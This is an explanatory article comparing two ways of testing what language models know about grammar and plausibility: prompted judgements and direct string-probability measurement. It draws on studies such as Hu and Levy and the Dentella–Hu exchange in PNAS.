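# Whether prompted answers reveal what a language model believes: prompting versus direct probability measurement

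## Two ways of finding out what a language model knows

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models. Researchers have two main ways to find out what a model has learned, such as whether it has picked up a rule of English grammar. They can ask it a question and score the reply, or they can directly read the probabilities it assigns to words and sentences, which it computes anyway to produce text. The two methods often give different results for the same model and the same sentences.

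### Tokens and their probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the program draws one word from this distribution, adds it to the end and computes a new distribution for the next word. Language models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

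A chat works the same way, with the user's question as the start of a text and the reply as its continuation. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles" to "Darwin", because its training text contained many questions followed by answers. Both testing methods therefore use the same operation, but they differ in what text the researcher feeds in and which part of the output they look at.

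A model that assigns probabilities to single tokens also assigns one to any whole sentence. The chain rule of probability gives it as a product, in which each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

In an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) calculate the probability of "I want English food" using a much older kind of model that looks back only one word. They multiply 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68 to get about 0.000031, where the last factor is the probability that the sentence ends after "food". *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) gives a formula for modern models that multiplies probabilities in the same way, but with tokens instead of words and an end-of-string symbol for the final factor.

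Products like this soon become too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of the five factors are −1.39, −1.11, −6.81, −0.69 and −0.39, and their sum, −10.39, is the log probability of the string. A log probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the string. Nearly two thirds of the total here comes from the word "English", which seldom followed "want" in the restaurant queries that supplied the counts. A single unusual word can affect the total more than everything else in a sentence, which makes it hard to learn about grammar from these numbers.

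### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers first train a modern language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, which produces a base model. They then train it on many instructions paired with suitable responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Two more rounds of training commonly follow, one on human preferences between replies and one on problems with checkable answers.

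A researcher who asks a base model a question may not get an answer. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures from early work with GPT. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, about the theory of gravity. When told to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote an English sentence in which the small dog crossed the road. Neither output is good evidence that the model had learned nothing about the moon or about French. The model was continuing the text, and a plausible continuation of a request need not be an answer. Reading string probabilities avoids this problem, because a base model assigns a probability to every string whether or not it can follow instructions.

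### Minimal pairs

Length and rare words both lower a sentence's log probability, so the log probability of a single sentence is weak evidence of whether it is grammatical. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one controlled respect. A classic example comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), a study of an older type of neural network. The pair is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". The subject is the plural "keys", but the singular "cabinet" comes right before the verb, so a model that merely matched the verb to the nearest noun would give a higher probability to the sentence with "is".

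Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, define the idea more strictly. The ungrammatical sentence must be a likely failed attempt to express the same message as its partner, and it must contain exactly one error. Their example of a bad comparison is "Cordelia went to the store herself" against "He went to the store herself". The second is ungrammatical, but a model may be right to assign it the higher probability, because people write "he" far more often than they write about anyone named Cordelia.

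Linguists have built large sets of such pairs. *BLiMP* (2019), an English test set, covers 67 types of contrast with 1,000 pairs each, which were generated from templates and checked against human judgements. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, applied the method beyond grammar in the narrow sense, using pairs in which both sentences are fine on their own but only one fits the context. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", with the stress on "senator", sounds right, while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" sounds wrong.

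### Three readings of the same model

A researcher can use a minimal pair to take at least three different measurements, two of which are called "log probability".

One way is direct measurement, which uses the probability the model assigns to the expression being tested, without asking it a question. For example, a researcher feeds in "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next token, or compares the probabilities of the two full sentences.

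Researchers can also measure the probability of an answer token. The researcher writes a metalinguistic prompt, which is a request to judge a piece of language. The researcher may show the model both sentences and ask which is better (a forced choice), or show it one and ask whether it is acceptable. The researcher then compares the probabilities of "1" and "2", or of "Yes" and "No", where the answer should come.

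Finally, the researcher can let the model write its reply and read the text.

The second reading causes most of the confusion. It is the log probability of the digit "1", not of a sentence about keys. Many studies of "prompting" use this reading and never look at generated text. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, scored their sentence questions by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" or "1" and "2". Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, did much the same. Pasternak took all of the study's scores, including the prompted ones, from token probabilities. By contrast, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, had each model generate an answer and checked whether the answer's option label was correct.

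The first token of a model's reply may not be its answer, because the model may open with "Sure" or "The better sentence is". Song and colleagues dealt with this by adding "My answer is" to the end of the prompt and measuring the next token. This does not help with models that reason in writing before they answer, because the probability of an answer such as "1" right after the question does not reflect any change the reasoning would have made.

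### A worked example

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "are" and 0.06 to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and spreads the rest over other tokens such as "were". The log difference is log 0.30 − log 0.06, or about 1.61, which means "are" is five times as likely as "is".

For whole sentences, the direct preference score is

$$\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

where $S_1$ is the sentence with "are" and $S_2$ the sentence with "is". The shared opening adds the same amount to both terms and cancels. What remains is the 1.61 from the verb plus any difference in the words after it. If "on the table" has a probability of 0.010 after "are" and 0.008 after "is", that adds another 0.22, and Direct comes to 1.83. A positive score means that the model favours the grammatical sentence.

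The researcher then asks the model which of the same two sentences is better English, 1 or 2. The researcher asks twice, swapping the order of the sentences the second time. The last column of the table assumes that the program always outputs the most probable token.

| Order of the options | P("1") | P("2") | Log difference in favour of "are" | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "are" sentence is option 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | +1.25 | "1", which is right |
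| "are" sentence is option 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.45 | "1", which is wrong |

Song and colleagues compute the prompted preference as the average over the two orders. With $p_1$ for the prompt that lists $S_1$ first and $p_2$ for the prompt that lists it second,

$$\text{Meta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\log P(\text{"1"} \mid p_1) - \log P(\text{"2"} \mid p_1)\big) + \big(\log P(\text{"2"} \mid p_2) - \log P(\text{"1"} \mid p_2)\big)\Big]$$

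In the example, this gives (1.25 − 0.45) / 2 = 0.40. Pasternak used the labels "A" and "B" and counted an item as correct if the log probabilities of the two right answers had a higher sum than those of the two wrong ones. This is algebraically equivalent to Meta being above zero.

For this imaginary model, direct measurement shows a clear preference for "are" (1.83), answer tokens show a weak one (0.40), and the written answers are right half the time. The arithmetic is correct in each case. The sizes of the two scores can't be compared, because the first score compares sentences and the second compares digits. Researchers usually compare the scores' signs instead, or check across many items whether they rise and fall together.

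### Why both orders are needed

The model in the table leans towards answering "1" whichever sentence is option 1. A preference of 0.40 for the right sentence and a lean of 0.85 towards option 1 would produce the figures +1.25 and −0.45. The lean raises the first figure and lowers the second, so averaging them removes it, though completely only if it is equally strong in both orders. A single order would not be enough to separate the preference from the lean. A model that always answered "1", regardless of grammar, would get full marks on a test that listed every good sentence first.

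This tendency to favour an option for its place or label, regardless of its content, is called position bias. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two possible sources. The label may be a likely token, as "A" is more frequent than "D" in ordinary English. Or the model may favour a place in the list, such as the last option because it is the most recent. Swapping the sentences but keeping the labels in place cancels both effects, but it cannot show which one caused the bias.

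Li and colleagues measured how large the bias is on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They moved the correct answer of every question to A, then to B, C and D, and took the difference between a model's best and worst scores. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the gap was 15.3 percentage points when it answered straight away, and 56.9 points when five sample questions with answers came first. DeepSeek-V4, roughly a thousand times larger, had a gap of 8.1 points when it answered straight away and 1.5 after an instruction to think step by step. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English with or without that instruction, but 20.8 points on a smaller Chinese version of the test with step-by-step thinking. Size and written reasoning help, but not enough to make it safe to test in one order only.

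### What "know" and "believe" mean here

When researchers write that a model knows a rule, they usually mean only that their chosen measurement separates the right form from the wrong one on new items more often than chance. "Believe" is a stronger word because it implies that the model treats a claim as true with some consistency, across different ways of asking and different uses of the claim. No single probability or reply can establish that consistency.

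Even in the modest sense, a claim about what a model knows depends on the method of measurement. Hu and Levy point out that to answer a metalinguistic prompt correctly, a model must at least have learned the distinction and be able to report on it when asked. A wrong answer doesn't show which of these is missing. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would grasp sentence structure as well as any other model, but it could not answer the question "Is this sentence grammatical?" Yet some researchers have drawn large conclusions from prompts alone. Hu and Levy cite a 2023 study in which Dentella and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for judgements about uncommon constructions and concluded that it critically lacked understanding even of frequent words.

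Direct measurement also has limits. Song and colleagues treat string probabilities as the ground truth about a model's linguistic knowledge. That is true almost by definition for next-word prediction, but it needs an argument for grammar, because a string's probability also reflects how likely anyone is to say it. A high probability for "are" also doesn't establish what a chatbot will tell an English learner who asks which verb is right, and the ability to give that written answer is what matters to the learner.

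Researchers often can't use direct measurement because it needs access to the model's output probabilities, which most companies that sell access to their models withhold. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed the option to read arbitrary token log probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Song and colleagues limited their study to 21 openly available models because of such restrictions.

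## The first direct comparison of prompted judgements and string probabilities

The linguist Roni Katzir was one of the researchers who drew large conclusions from prompts. He asked ChatGPT which of two English sentences was better. One contained "the person that Mary met and that John will talk to Ed about", where both joined clauses leave a gap for the person. In the other, John will talk to Ed "about his new idea", which fills the second gap and breaks a rule of English. ChatGPT preferred the ungrammatical sentence. In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir (2023) used this example to argue that children bring to language a bias that these models lack. He added that four other models had failed on the same rule in an earlier study.

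Hu and Levy mention Katzir's example among several theoretical claims that rest on prompting. A model may answer wrongly because it fails to report a rule it has learned, so they compared prompted judgements with string probabilities directly. If a model reported perfectly, "are" and "is" would each have the same probability after "The keys to the cabinet" as after a question that quotes those words and asks what comes next, but training on next-token prediction doesn't guarantee this.

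### The design

Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and three OpenAI models. The OpenAI models were text-curie-001, a version of GPT-3; text-davinci-002, which had supervised training on example responses; and text-davinci-003, which also had reinforcement learning. The Flan-T5 models were also trained on a large collection of instruction-based tasks, so the failures can't all come from base models that continue a question instead of answering it.

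The models did four tasks:

- In word prediction, the model had to predict the last word of a sentence. Hu and Levy used 384 simple factual sentences about things like butterflies and accordions. These had been public since 2018 and might have been in the training data, so they added 222 items from news articles published in late March 2023.
- In word comparison, the model had to choose between a plausible and an implausible last word, in 395 pairs.
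- In sentence judgement, the model had to decide whether a single sentence was good English. The sentences came from 345 minimal pairs in SyntaxGym, a collection of grammar tests, and 390 in BLiMP.
- In sentence comparison, the model saw both sentences of the same pairs and had to pick the better one.

Each task had one direct method and three zero-shot prompts, which contained no solved examples. The table shows one word-comparison item under each method. In every row, the researchers compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" as the next word.

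| Method | Text the model received |
|---|---|
| Direct | "The archer released the" |
| Simple question | A question asking whether "arrow" or "interview" is more likely to come next, then "The archer released the" |
| Instruction | A line telling the model that it is a helpful writing assistant, an instruction to choose between the two words, then "The archer released the" |
| Complex question | "The archer released the", introduced as the beginning of an English sentence, then the question, then "Answer:" |

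In the simple question and the instruction, the unfinished sentence comes last, so a model could get the item right by continuing the sentence without following the request. The complex question puts other text between the sentence and the answer, so just continuing the sentence helps less.

Continuing the text does not help the model in the two sentence tasks. For the pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", the direct method compares the probabilities of the two sentences. The sentence judgement prompts ask whether one of them is a good sentence of English, and Hu and Levy compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The sentence comparison prompts show both sentences, and the researchers compare the probabilities of "1" and "2". Hu and Levy ran these prompts with the sentences in both orders and averaged the results.

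The direct measurement differs slightly among the six models. The Flan-T5 models learned to fill in missing stretches of text, so they don't produce a sentence's probability by the chain rule. For these models, Hu and Levy hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities of the hidden words, which is a reasonable substitute but a different quantity.

### Results

Direct measurement nearly always gave the best score, but the smallest Flan-T5 model predicted words best when given an instruction, and the largest did relatively well with the complex question. The two davinci models also did relatively well with prompts on word comparison.

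Every model that scored above chance was more accurate when the prompt showed both sentences of a pair together. Part of this gain may come from how sentence judgement was scored. A model was marked correct on a good sentence if it gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No", and on a bad sentence if it gave "No" the higher probability. A model biased towards "Yes" can therefore score 50%, which is chance, even if it consistently gives "Yes" a higher probability after good sentences than after bad ones. The direct method avoids this problem because it always compares the two sentences in a pair, which could explain some of its lead on sentence judgement.

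Hu and Levy also checked whether the two kinds of measurement agreed item by item. For word prediction, they correlated the log probabilities of the correct word under the direct method and under each prompt. For the other tasks, they correlated the size of the preference for the better option. A correlation of 1 means that the two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. These are averages over the six models:

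| Task | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Word comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Sentence judgement | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sentence comparison | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Hu and Levy conclude that agreement weakens as the task and the prompt move further from plain word prediction. This is broadly right, and agreement is much lower in the sentence tasks than in the word tasks. But the wording of the prompt made almost no difference in the sentence tasks, perhaps because every version there ends in a label rather than a continuation of the sentence. The wording effect is clearest in text-curie-001, whose correlation on word prediction was 0.95 with the simple question and 0.43 with the complex one. For the davinci models, though, the complex question agreed best with direct measurement on word comparison.

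The models also split into two groups, so the average correlation of 0.23 on sentence comparison describes none of them. Four models had correlations between 0.39 and 0.49, which means their prompted and direct preferences were moderately related. The smallest Flan-T5 model had correlations between −0.32 and −0.23, and text-curie-001 had correlations between −0.20 and zero. For these two, the prompted preferences were close to useless as a guide to the direct ones.

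A small test in Mandarin Chinese with text-davinci-003 produced the result that least fits the general claim that direct measurement outperforms prompting. Prompts and direct measurement disagreed again, and showing both sentences in the prompt helped again, but on sentence comparison the direct method scored only 0.6 while the prompts scored 0.8. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may be poor at scoring a Chinese sentence with no context, and that the Chinese text in the prompt helps. If so, direct measurement has performance problems of its own, because a sentence with no context is also an unusual input.

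Hu and Levy acknowledge that they tried only three prompts per task and gave no solved examples, which might have brought the two methods' results closer together. They tested no chat models because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for them. The models they did test are now old and mostly small, and other researchers have since repeated the comparison on larger and newer ones. Hu and Levy don't argue for giving up prompting altogether, since some questions are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less grammatical.

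### Plausible and implausible events

Hu and Levy's word-comparison prompts asked which word was likely to come next, even though the pairs were about what is plausible in the world. A model might do better if asked about plausibility directly. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) asked models this in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT, which let them see how instruction tuning affects each measurement.

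Their test sentences came in three sets. In the first, the implausible sentence was impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". In the second, it was possible but had a less likely object, as in "The actor won the battle" instead of "The actor won the award". In the third, it swapped the roles of two people, so that a boy tutored his nanny. The third set is the hardest because both versions contain the same words and both could happen.

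Log probabilities worked well for all six models, favouring the plausible sentence in 93% to 97% of the pairs with impossible events, 91% to 93% of the pairs with a different object and 71% to 82% of the pairs with swapped roles. Human ratings favoured it in 100%, 99% and 95%. Prompts worked far less well. Both versions of Falcon and MPT scored at chance on every prompt in the main comparison, although their log probabilities distinguished plausible from implausible sentences in the same pairs.

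Mistral is the interesting case. These are its scores on the pairs with swapped roles:

| Method | Chance | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of the two sentences | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Which of the two is more plausible, 1 or 2? | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| A definition of plausibility, then a yes-or-no question about one sentence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A rating of one sentence from 1 to 7 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
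| A plain yes-or-no question about one sentence | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Instruction tuning lowered the direct score by 9 points and raised the score on the first prompt by 21. A researcher who used only log probabilities would have underestimated the tuned model, which is the reverse of the mistake Hu and Levy warned about. But a researcher who used any of the other three prompts would have underestimated it by more. The results support Kauf and colleagues' view that log probabilities are more dependable than prompting, but they don't support treating log probabilities as an upper limit on what a model can show.

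Neither the wording of the prompts nor the use of answer probabilities instead of generated text seems to explain the weak prompted results. Kauf and colleagues tried other wordings, such as asking whether a sentence "makes sense", and the pattern stayed the same. They also let the models write up to 20 tokens freely and looked for a valid number in the reply. The results were roughly the same as when they restricted the models to valid numbers.

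A second experiment showed that the result of direct measurement depends on whether the researcher measures the probability of a single word or of the whole sentence. "The girl had a little beak" is odd by itself but makes sense if the girl has dressed up as a canary for Halloween. Kauf and colleagues compared its probability after that context and after an unhelpful one, which said only that Anna was a very cute child. The word "beak" was more probable after the canary context in 90% to 99% of items, depending on the model, but the whole sentence was more probable in only 76% to 84%. The difference was less consistent for whole sentences because the models adjusted to the surprising word once they had processed it, and the words that followed were sometimes more probable after the unhelpful context.

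All of these results are for English and for models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Kauf and colleagues also note that their human participants rated many sentences in a row and could refer back to their earlier answers, while the models were given each sentence alone.

### Competence and performance

Hu and Levy propose to describe the gap with an old distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance is how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". They suggest that if language models have anything like this distinction, string probabilities are a natural place to look for competence, and answers to prompts are performance.

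Katzir denies that language models have a distinction between competence and performance. People often fail to understand sentences like "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" because their working memory is limited, and they often succeed if they get more time. Katzir gave GPT-3.5 a similar sentence, and it failed, then failed again when he told it to think a bit longer. In his view, a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, and "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy interpret him as making a point about how the models work. The architecture, the weights and the preceding text fix the probabilities of the next token, and the model computes them every time, so nothing like tiredness or a noisy room can affect how its knowledge determines its output.

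Firestone (2020) had already argued for the opposing view in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, which is mainly about image recognition. He argues that machines face constraints that can hide knowledge, such as having to choose from a fixed list of labels, and that researchers must allow for these before they interpret a failure. He borrowed this method from developmental psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists show them a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Their poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Lampinen (2023), whom Hu and Levy cite for the same position, argued that a fair comparison needs careful control of performance conditions for both people and machines.

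A subject that failed an unfair test may also fail a fair one. Firestone's other example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised among people. Because a chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unable to produce English words, researchers taught Nim American Sign Language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

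Katzir's claim that extra time is useless to a model has become harder to defend. Hu and Levy already noted in 2023 that models can correct errors if the prompt includes solved examples or they write out their reasoning first. Katzir could reply that the reasoning becomes part of the preceding text, so the model is computing a new distribution rather than recomputing the old one. But a person who rereads a difficult sentence is in a fairly similar position, and Katzir counts that as evidence of competence.

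His other point, that a model's output always reflects its competence, weakens Hu and Levy's argument less than it first seems to. To choose between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" in a prompt, a model needs the agreement rule, an understanding of the question and a way of turning its preference into "1" or "2". If it gets the answer wrong, we can agree to blame its competence, but we still don't know which of these it lacks.

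Katzir's objection does have force against the idea that string probabilities are the model's competence. Both measurements read next-token probabilities from the same network, and only the preceding text differs. It isn't obvious why one of them should count as knowledge and the other as behaviour. The best reason is that direct measurement makes fewer extra demands, but it still makes some, as the Mandarin result and the canary sentences show. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, also challenge this idea. The best single probability cut-off they found for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences classified only 55% to 61% correctly, depending on the model and the test set. He, Nie and colleagues, in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, look for competence in the activity of a model's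 internal layers instead. In slides from January 2026, Katzir (2026) still lists competence and performance among his considerations about how language models are built.

### What a failed prompt leaves open

Hu and Levy's conclusion does not depend on settling that argument. Failing a prompt doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the rule, because the model may have the rule but be unable to report on it. Passing isn't ambiguous in this way, since a model that passes by using the rule must have both the rule and the ability to report on it.

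Failing a prompted test can still be some evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule. Suppose a researcher thinks it is 50% likely that a model has learned the rule. She expects a model with the rule to pass her test 40% of the time, because such models are bad at answering questions about language, and a model without it to pass 5% of the time by luck. By Bayes' theorem, a failure lowers her estimate to about 39%, while a pass raises it to about 89%.

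A failure is more informative if she first checks that the model can handle questions of the same form about rules it certainly has. If that check convinces her that a model with the rule would pass 95% of the time, a failure lowers her estimate of the probability that the model has the rule to 5%. Researchers were in this position with Nim once they had dealt with the problem of his vocal tract.

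How strongly a pass suggests that a model has the rule depends on whether the 5% figure for luck is right. If the test always lists the good sentence first, or if its items and answers were in the training data, models without the rule may pass almost as often as models with it, and a pass is then very weak evidence. But a critic has to show that the test has one of these faults, because the fact that prompts can hide knowledge is no reason to doubt a right answer.

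## Testing models and people on the same sentences

In 2023 and 2024, two groups published opposite conclusions about the same OpenAI models in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. One group asked the models whether sentences were grammatical and concluded that the models couldn't tell. The other compared the probabilities the models assigned to reworked versions of the sentences and concluded that the models had a strong grasp of grammar, much like people's. Both groups used judgements from the same 80 people, so they also disagreed about what counts as a fair comparison between a person and a model.

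### Yes-or-no questions about 80 sentences

*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) tested text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. It used ten sentences, half of them ungrammatical, for each of eight constructions. The constructions were verb agreement across an intervening noun, reflexive pronouns, clauses nested inside clauses (centre embedding), comparatives, leftover pronouns, words like "ever" that need a negative, and the order of adjectives and of adverbs.

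Some of these sentences are hard for people too. "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did" sounds fine until you try to work out what it means. "The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism for a bad trial" is ungrammatical because "no" is inside the clause about businessmen, where it can't support "ever".

The researchers asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence, in random order, which gave 800 judgements per model. Overall accuracy was 57%, slightly above chance, and 75% of all answers were "yes". The last two columns show how often each model answered "yes" to grammatical and to ungrammatical sentences. Because half the sentences were grammatical, these rates can be calculated from the model's accuracy and its overall share of "yes" answers.

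| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" overall | "Yes" to grammatical | "Yes" to ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% |

Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models are not sensitive to the violations in the ungrammatical sentences. This slightly overstates their results, since each model answered "yes" more often to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, by 11 to 18 percentage points. Still, a model that accepts 84% of ungrammatical sentences is not a reliable judge of grammaticality.

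The models also changed their previous answer roughly a fifth of the time when a sentence was repeated. Random sampling can produce this pattern, though Dentella and colleagues, who ran the models on default settings, take it as a sign that the models weren't applying any rule. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) note that a model's stability depends largely on its temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.87 every time, two independent draws will differ with probability 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, or about 23%. At a temperature of zero, the same model would always answer "yes".

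Sampling doesn't explain the low accuracy, though. When the researchers kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose to 85%.

For comparison, 80 native English speakers answered the same question by pressing C for correct or N for not correct. Each person judged the ten sentences for one construction ten times each. People and models did not differ significantly on grammatical sentences, but people did far better on ungrammatical ones. People also became more accurate and consistent with repetition, but the models did not.

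### The sentences rebuilt as minimal pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected in a letter to the journal, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, that the models might have failed because they couldn't interpret the phrase "grammatically correct". This objection is in line with Hu and Levy's earlier argument. They matched every sentence with another to form a minimal pair, and compared the probabilities that the two davinci models assigned to the strings in each pair. Both models scored at or near 100% on seven of the eight constructions. The exception was centre embedding, on which people had scored only 47.1%.

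They then compared the models with people sentence by sentence. For each sentence, they calculated the difference in surprisal (negative log probability) between it and its partner, and correlated this with the share of people who had accepted the sentence. The correlations were −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003, so people tended to accept a sentence more often when its surprisal was lower relative to its partner's. Part of the correlation reflects agreement about which sentences are grammatical, because a grammatical sentence tends to have lower surprisal than its partner and a higher acceptance rate. Separate correlations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would be better evidence that models and people agree about degrees of acceptability, but the letter doesn't give them.

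Hu and colleagues also questioned the original study's grammaticality labels. Of the people who judged sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", 43% accepted them, although the study had labelled them ungrammatical. On the reflexive pronouns, one group of people followed the labels and another accepted every sentence, perhaps because they use "themselves" for a single person. Dentella and colleagues had attributed people's errors partly to variation between speakers and partly to factors such as tiredness and distraction. If many of these errors are real disagreements about English, someone can get a low accuracy score just by disagreeing with the researchers.

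Finally, they reran the prompts with the same instruction people had been given, to respond with C or N. The original study had let the models answer freely. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002, so text-davinci-003's bias seems to have come from the format of the question. But both davinci models still performed near chance, which supports the original finding that they were bad at judging sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people when scored against the original labels.

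### The dispute over equal treatment

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, argued that this method held models to a lower standard than people. People had judged one sentence at a time, while the models only had to give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability. In their view, a sentence either breaks a rule or it doesn't, and speakers can tell without comparing it to another. They also objected that no single probability cut-off separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well, but the 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues predicts poor separation even for a model that has learned the grammar.

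Two of Leivada and colleagues' complaints concern the letter's methods. Less than half of the rebuilt material came from the original study, which is partly unavoidable because every sentence had to be paired with another. The scoring also wrongly counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer of "C". Leivada and colleagues don't say how many replies were like this, so it is hard to tell how much such replies affected the scores.

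The same instructions make the same test only if models and people both understand them. The main complaint, about equal standards, assumes that they do. A child can fail a test because she doesn't understand the question, and Hu and Frank (2024) argue in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that removing such obstacles makes a test a purer measure of the ability rather than a more lenient one.

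Dentella and colleagues had anticipated this objection and gave two replies. First, they said that ChatGPT displays a warning when it can't carry out a request, and no warnings appeared. This reply is weak, because a model can misread a question and answer it anyway. Second, they argued that if critics can dismiss any test designed for people as unsuitable for models, nobody can refute the claim that models have human-like language.

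The second reply is good, but separately checking that the model understands the question would address it. The 2023 study checked understanding only in people. Participants saw "The new door is red" and "Red is new door the" five times each, and the researchers discarded the data of 14 further people who got any of these wrong. The 800 judgements per model included no such items. If text-davinci-003 had accepted the scrambled sentence, the rule for people would have excluded its data.

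Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, add that probabilities are not linguistic behaviour, only numbers that people interpret. But psychologists also interpret numbers when they time how long a baby stares at a floating object, and we accept those times as evidence of what the baby knows.

The reply's argument about the phrase "human-like" is stronger. Hu and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with people's yes-or-no judgements, although two of them had argued elsewhere that prompted judgements and probabilities are different measurements. They could have asked people to choose between the sentences in each pair, which would have given a human score on nearly the same task.

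People's scores also depend on the method, which can affect whether a model outperforms them. Rakshit and colleagues gave 120 people a reading test from a later study by Dentella's group, with questions such as whether Mary was kissed if Mary kissed Alice. People scored 85% when they could see the statements and the question together, and 73% when the question came afterwards and they couldn't reread. GPT-5 answered every question correctly. GPT-4 scored higher than the people who couldn't reread, but not higher than those who could.

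### What the models had learned

The exchange refutes the claim that the models had not learned the relevant rules of grammar, at least for the two davinci models and seven of the constructions. These models consistently gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence when the two versions differed only in the feature at issue. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the field, likewise concludes that the negative results "should be strongly qualified". However, the evidence is narrower than the letter's title suggests, because it comes from a small set of English sentences and the letter gives no string probabilities for ChatGPT or GPT-4.

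Preferring the better of two sentences also shows less ability than recognising a bad sentence by itself. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) accepts this point from Leivada and her co-authors but finds that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, can beat string probability on single sentences as well as on pairs. If so, a model may have information about whether a single sentence is grammatical even when a probability cut-off gives poor results.

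### Whether models can judge sentences

Both groups found that the davinci models were poor judges, so that finding stands, but it doesn't carry over to later models. In a September 2023 test, published in 2025, Dentella and colleagues put their original question to ChatGPT-4, using four constructions on which earlier models had done poorly. ChatGPT-4 scored 80%, and people had scored 76%. Its accuracy was 93.5% on grammatical sentences, which implies about 66% on ungrammatical ones, so it still leaned towards "yes", though much less than earlier models. The sentences had been online for months by the time of the test, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may have been trained on them.

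Judgements still vary widely with the language and the construction. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 rated sentences for acceptability and scored 100% on two English constructions. On joined clauses that must share a gap, as in Katzir's example, it scored 83% in English and 29% in Norwegian. It scored 78% on another Norwegian construction, so a general failure to understand the task is unlikely to explain the 29%.

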